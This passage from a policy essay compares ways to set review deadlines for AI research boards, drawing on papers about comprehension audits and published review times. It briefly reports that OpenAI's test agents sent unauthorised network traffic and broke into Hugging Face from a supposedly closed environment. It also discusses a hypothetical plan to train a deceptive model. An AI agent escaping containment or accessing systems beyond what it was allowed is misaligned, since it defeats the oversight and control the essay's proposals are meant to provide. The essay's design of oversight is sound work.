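An experiment may also be harder to contain than its plan suggests, and a power to halt it protects the public only if somebody notices the problem and understands its significance. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from what was meant to be a closed test. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised network traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI could have stopped the tests during those two months but had no clear reason to.

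Reviewers also lack agreed tests for several of the gravest dangers. In a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal evaluations, Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself. A board could spend 30 days on a research plan that raises these dangers without knowing what result would count as a warning. This is a strong reason not to treat the board's silence as evidence of safety, but a weaker reason to extend the deadline, because the tests would still be missing after 90 days.

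Finally, AI may increase the number of proposals faster than it helps reviewers check them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since good code needs fewer of them and a reviewer may read carefully without writing any. But the trend is what one would expect if reviewers were falling behind.

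Suppose the hypothetical board now receives 80 proposals a month and, with AI's help, can read 40. Under affirmative approval, the wait after a year would be 12 months. Under the 30-day default, half of all plans would start unread. But the number of high-risk plans would have grown only from 12 to 24, and the board could still read them all. The growth in submissions is therefore more a reason to exempt high-risk plans from the default than to abandon it for the rest.

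### Checks that do not depend on reading every plan

Bodkin and colleagues would deal with the volume by sampling. Independent auditors inside a company would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they could not, work on it and any release that depended on it would stop until they could. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release.

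A research board could use such audits on plans that went ahead before the board had read them. The audit would at least discourage a team from letting AI agents run an experiment that nobody on the team understands. It would not show that the experiment was safe, because a team can understand a dangerous experiment. Nobody has yet reported trying these audits at a leading AI company, so the burden on researchers is unknown.

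Rosenbacke and colleagues propose the opposite of a default-to-proceed deadline: reviewers would have "no deadline set by the laboratory". They want each laboratory to publish two figures for every new generation of its models. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review, with an independent body defining beforehand what the review must contain.

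The laboratory would also publish, in advance, what reviewers must finish before it takes the next major step. If it trains a new generation while serious questions about the last one are still open, it builds up what the paper calls review debt. To invent an example, suppose a company builds one model in six months and reviewers check it in two. It builds the next, more capable model in three months, but reviewers need four to check it. The company could then have a third model ready before reviewers had finished checking the second. The two figures would show this, though Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that neither measures safety and that a long review can still be a bad one.

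Their plan would remove the incentive to rush that worries critics of OpenAI's proposed deadline, but the reviewers, like the regulator in Carpenter's stopping model, might never finish. Defining the review beforehand helps by giving the team a list to complete, though a cautious body could make that list very long.

The phrase rules out only a deadline set by the laboratory, so an independent body or a legislature could still set one. The paper also includes time limits elsewhere. A concern raised by a supervisor inside a laboratory would go to a named senior person, then the board of directors, then an outside body, with a time limit at each step. An emergency stop would be short unless the outside body extended it, and the laboratory would have a right to a fast appeal. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act.

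The paper proposes only one immediate step, which is to publish how long reviews take. Binding stops would need a contract signed by several laboratories, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals. The authors expect companies to game the figures. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. Publishing review times would still be useful under any rule, because it would start a record that AI research review doesn't yet have.

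### Comparing the designs

Drafters have at least six tools for designing a research board's review deadline, most of them already used in other fields. The table compares them by whether the team gets a firm date, whether a dangerous plan can start without being reviewed, and what happens if the board has too few reviewers.

| Design | Firm date for the team? | Can a dangerous plan start unread? | If the board is overloaded |
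|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as approval, for reversible low-risk work only | Yes, for that work | Only if the board misfiles it | Low-risk plans start unread |
| Silence sends the plan to a named official | For the handover, not for a decision | No | The official inherits the queue |
| One extension, with reasons | Yes, but later | Yes, once the extension ends | Unread starts begin later |
| Limit on clock stops | Protects a date set by another rule | Depends on the default | The board may refuse instead |
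| Power to halt work later | No effect | Yes, but the board may limit the damage | Monitoring loses staff to new plans |
| Published counts of expired clocks | No effect | No effect | Outsiders can see the overload |

Treating silence as approval for low-risk work saves the most time for the least danger, provided the board can tell which work is low-risk. A research rule could gain some of the tower rule's clarity by asking factual questions, such as whether the model will have internet access, whether anyone outside the team will receive its weights, and whether it is more capable than models anyone can already download. The last question is the hardest to answer, given how far apart METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were. The board should also have someone test the team's containment before the clock starts, because a plan that describes the environment as closed may be wrong.

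For other work, a team should not be allowed to begin just because reviewers have not replied. Rosenbacke and colleagues list three actions that a supervisor should be able to stop: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed environment. These are a reasonable first list of actions that should require explicit approval. Computing power is the easiest of these thresholds to check, though a small model can be dangerous too. The list should include publishing the weights of any model with hazardous abilities, whatever its size.

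Requiring affirmative approval brings back the risk of endless delay. The best remedy is to send any plan the board hasn't decided on time to an official the team knows by name, who must decide within, say, two weeks. This works well when the committee is nervous, because an individual finds it harder to avoid a decision that everyone knows is theirs. A shortage of staff is harder to fix this way. If the board in the queue example sent its ten unread plans to one official each month, that person would have a third of the board's workload. The official would need money to hire outside reviewers, much as Texas lets developers do when a city is late. If the official also misses the date, the team should be able to treat the silence as a refusal and appeal.

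An extension suits a temporary surge. Suppose the invented board could extend every clock once, by a month, and always read the oldest plans first. The first plans would then start unread at the end of the fifth month instead of the first, which would give the board four extra months to hire someone. If it hired nobody, ten plans a month would start unread from then on, as before, and every plan would take up to two months. Requiring a plan-specific reason for each extension would stop the board from extending everything by habit, but an overloaded board would then lose much of the relief.

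Limits on stopping the clock matter most where hazards are unfamiliar, because a reviewer can always think of another question about a new kind of model. The tower rule's single list of missing items would suit a research board if it made an exception for dangers discovered later. The board would also have to be just as specific when refusing for lack of information. Otherwise, a board that can no longer stop the clock may refuse on day 29 instead.

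A board with the power to halt experiments also needs staff to monitor them while they run, and it should not pull those staff away to meet the 30-day review deadline. Random checks on experiments that started without the board reading their plans would make the best use of a small team. These checks would also show the board how often it sorts plans wrongly, which it can't learn from the plans it reads first.

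A university could publish how many deadlines its review board misses without waiting for a law, and doing so would take little work. But the board could easily lower that number by objecting to every plan on the last day, so it should also publish how many plans started unread, how many extensions it took, and how many objections it later withdrew even though the team had changed nothing.

Under a rule that combined these designs, the team with the deceptive model would file its plan on 1 March, after a test had confirmed that its computers were cut off from the internet. The plan would be classed as low-risk because the model is small and its weights will stay in the laboratory. If the board had not objected by 31 March, training could begin, and an inspector might visit in April. If the team later wanted to publish the weights so that others could repeat the experiment, it would have to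 wait for approval from the board or from the official who takes over when the board is late.
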